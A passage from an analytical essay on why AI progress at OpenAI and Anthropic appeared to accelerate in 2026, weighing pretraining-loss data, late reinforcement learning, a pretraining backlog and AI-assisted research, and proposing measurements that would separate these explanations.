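Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The table is a good reason not to extrapolate that far, because it shows that a company with a ceiling of 5.7 and one with no ceiling could both have doubled their pace by now, and their paces would differ only later.

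Davidson also argues that the speed-up can still be evidence for a feedback loop even if AI labour did not cause it. In that case, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster, the same research effort must be yielding more progress than before, which would also strengthen the loop. This argument holds if the higher yields last, but a company that adopted a powerful method late would show them only temporarily. Davidson raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately and says it "could still go either way".

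### Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict the next token. Pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting base model predicts text it has not seen. This loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model has to choose between. A perplexity of 2 means the next token is as uncertain as a coin toss.

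In November 2026 OpenAI published loss measurements for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all taken on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and 14% in the second.

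The second rate is more surprising than it looks, because loss normally falls by smaller and smaller amounts. If each tenfold increase in effective compute removes 10% of the loss that training can still remove, and that part starts at 1, the first three increases lower it by 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. Steady growth in effective compute therefore flattens the loss curve, so a steeper fall means that effective compute for pretraining grew much faster than before. The loss figures alone are not enough to determine whether more chips or better algorithms caused that growth.

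However, the first rate was unusually low. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. The improvement began with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, so OpenAI spent part of 2026 regaining a level it had already reached.

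The measurement is also in doubt. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which may affect comparisons with the oldest models. The sample of code is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase expresses doubt that it is.

On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve beside OpenAI's, and both fall over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He stresses, however, that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that follows. The levels of the two curves are hard to compare because loss also depends on the test text and on how each company divides it into tokens.

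Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so it can give a very different picture from benchmarks. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

A sevenfold acceleration in loss at one company could therefore come with a much smaller acceleration in capability. If pretraining had supplied a tenth of a company's yearly progress and then sped up sevenfold, while everything else stayed the same, total progress would be 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 times as fast. The one-tenth share is hypothetical, but pretraining probably contributed little at OpenAI from 2023 to late 2025, when its models became far more capable while their loss hardly changed.

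### A late start on reinforcement learning

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), offers an explanation of Anthropic's acceleration that does not assume AI contributed to it. The industry's best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. This acceleration was at OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, when their scores also began to rise about twice as fast.

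If AI agents had added a second boost, the industry's best scores should now be rising four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited AI agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to have caused it. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year later.

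The explanation fits METR's finding that progress is only 1.4 times as fast when the analysis includes all developers, since other companies had already sped up. Under this explanation, the acceleration came mainly from an algorithm, though one that also needs many chips. A company can move chips from other kinds of training to reinforcement learning without adding to its total any faster, but it cannot keep increasing the share used for reinforcement learning. dprkay suspects that this share is already too high to double again.

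METR also thinks that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, and it credits AI mainly with keeping progress fast in October 2026, so the timing is weaker evidence for nostalgebraist's account than it first appears. Both accounts could be right: reinforcement learning might have started the acceleration, and AI labour might have kept it going as the easy gains ran out.

Epoch AI found one measure that may help to separate them, WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI looked for the earlier acceleration in four sets of results and found it in all but WeirdML V2. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task, so faster progress on such tests at Anthropic would be difficult to explain by reinforcement learning alone.

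### Two years of progress at once

Reinforcement learning cannot explain OpenAI's falling loss, because developers measure loss before that stage. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes instead that OpenAI fixed its pretraining, after failing to scale it up for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart.

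After the repair, OpenAI could also use the computing power it had added in the meantime. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for a few overlapping runs, each larger than the last. gw considers this the best explanation so far, but does not claim it is certain.

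A backlog of unapplied improvements could look much like an acceleration. At METR's two rates, loss fell by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, and by about 0.12 in the following nine months. Averaged over the four years, the fall is 0.047 a year, less than a third of the recent rate. If people had found the improvements at a steady pace and OpenAI had applied them late, the true rate of progress might never have changed.

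According to gw, the acceleration came from algorithms that people discovered and chips that were already available to run them, so AI labour isn't needed to explain it. This account supports part of the hardware objection, since rapid progress came when spare chips were available. But it also shows that a company can accumulate enough chips for a large burst of progress before the software is ready. Such a burst ends when the company has used up its saved ideas and spare capacity.

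### Data that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | What drove progress | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more of the research (METR, Cotra) | AI labour, which finds better algorithms | Fast progress continues, and may speed up again, without faster growth in compute |
| Late reinforcement learning (nostalgebraist) | An algorithm, and more chips devoted to it | Anthropic's new pace holds for a time but does not rise again |
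| Repaired pretraining (gw) | Algorithms found by people, and spare chips | OpenAI's loss falls more slowly once the backlog is gone |
| A jump at Mythos, then help from AI (dprkay) | Probably a larger model at first, then AI labour | Progress continues at somewhat less than twice the old pace |

Knowing how much compute was used for each base model would help considerably in testing gw's account. OpenAI could also train small models with its methods from 2024 and from 2026, using the same number of operations for both. If the newer methods produced most of the fall in loss, algorithms were responsible, and the company could check the dates in its records to see whether researchers had found those methods before AI agents were good enough to help. Small runs might miss gains that appear only at scale, so the comparison would need models of several sizes.

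Comparing Anthropic's pretraining loss with its benchmark scores on the same dates would help identify the cause of any acceleration. If scores began to rise faster in late 2025 but loss did not fall faster, reinforcement learning is the more likely cause. If both sped up together, the cause was broader, such as more productive researchers or larger models. Anthropic could distinguish between these causes by publishing how much compute it used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments.

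None of those figures would directly measure the contribution of AI labour. A company could measure it by restricting some teams to last year's models for a few months, giving them as many chips and people as the other teams, and comparing how much each group improved the software. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial reason to avoid such a test, because the teams with older models would probably fall behind.

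Progress in 2027 will provide weaker evidence, but gathering it will not require anyone's cooperation. Because ideas get harder to find, Anthropic can keep up its doubled pace only if research labour, compute or the yield of research keeps growing faster than it used to. If the pace holds or rises while compute and hiring grow as before, the case that AI labour caused the acceleration will be much stronger. If the pace falls back towards the old rate, a one-time gain from reinforcement learning would better explain the acceleration, although a shortage of compute for experiments could also cause the slowdown.
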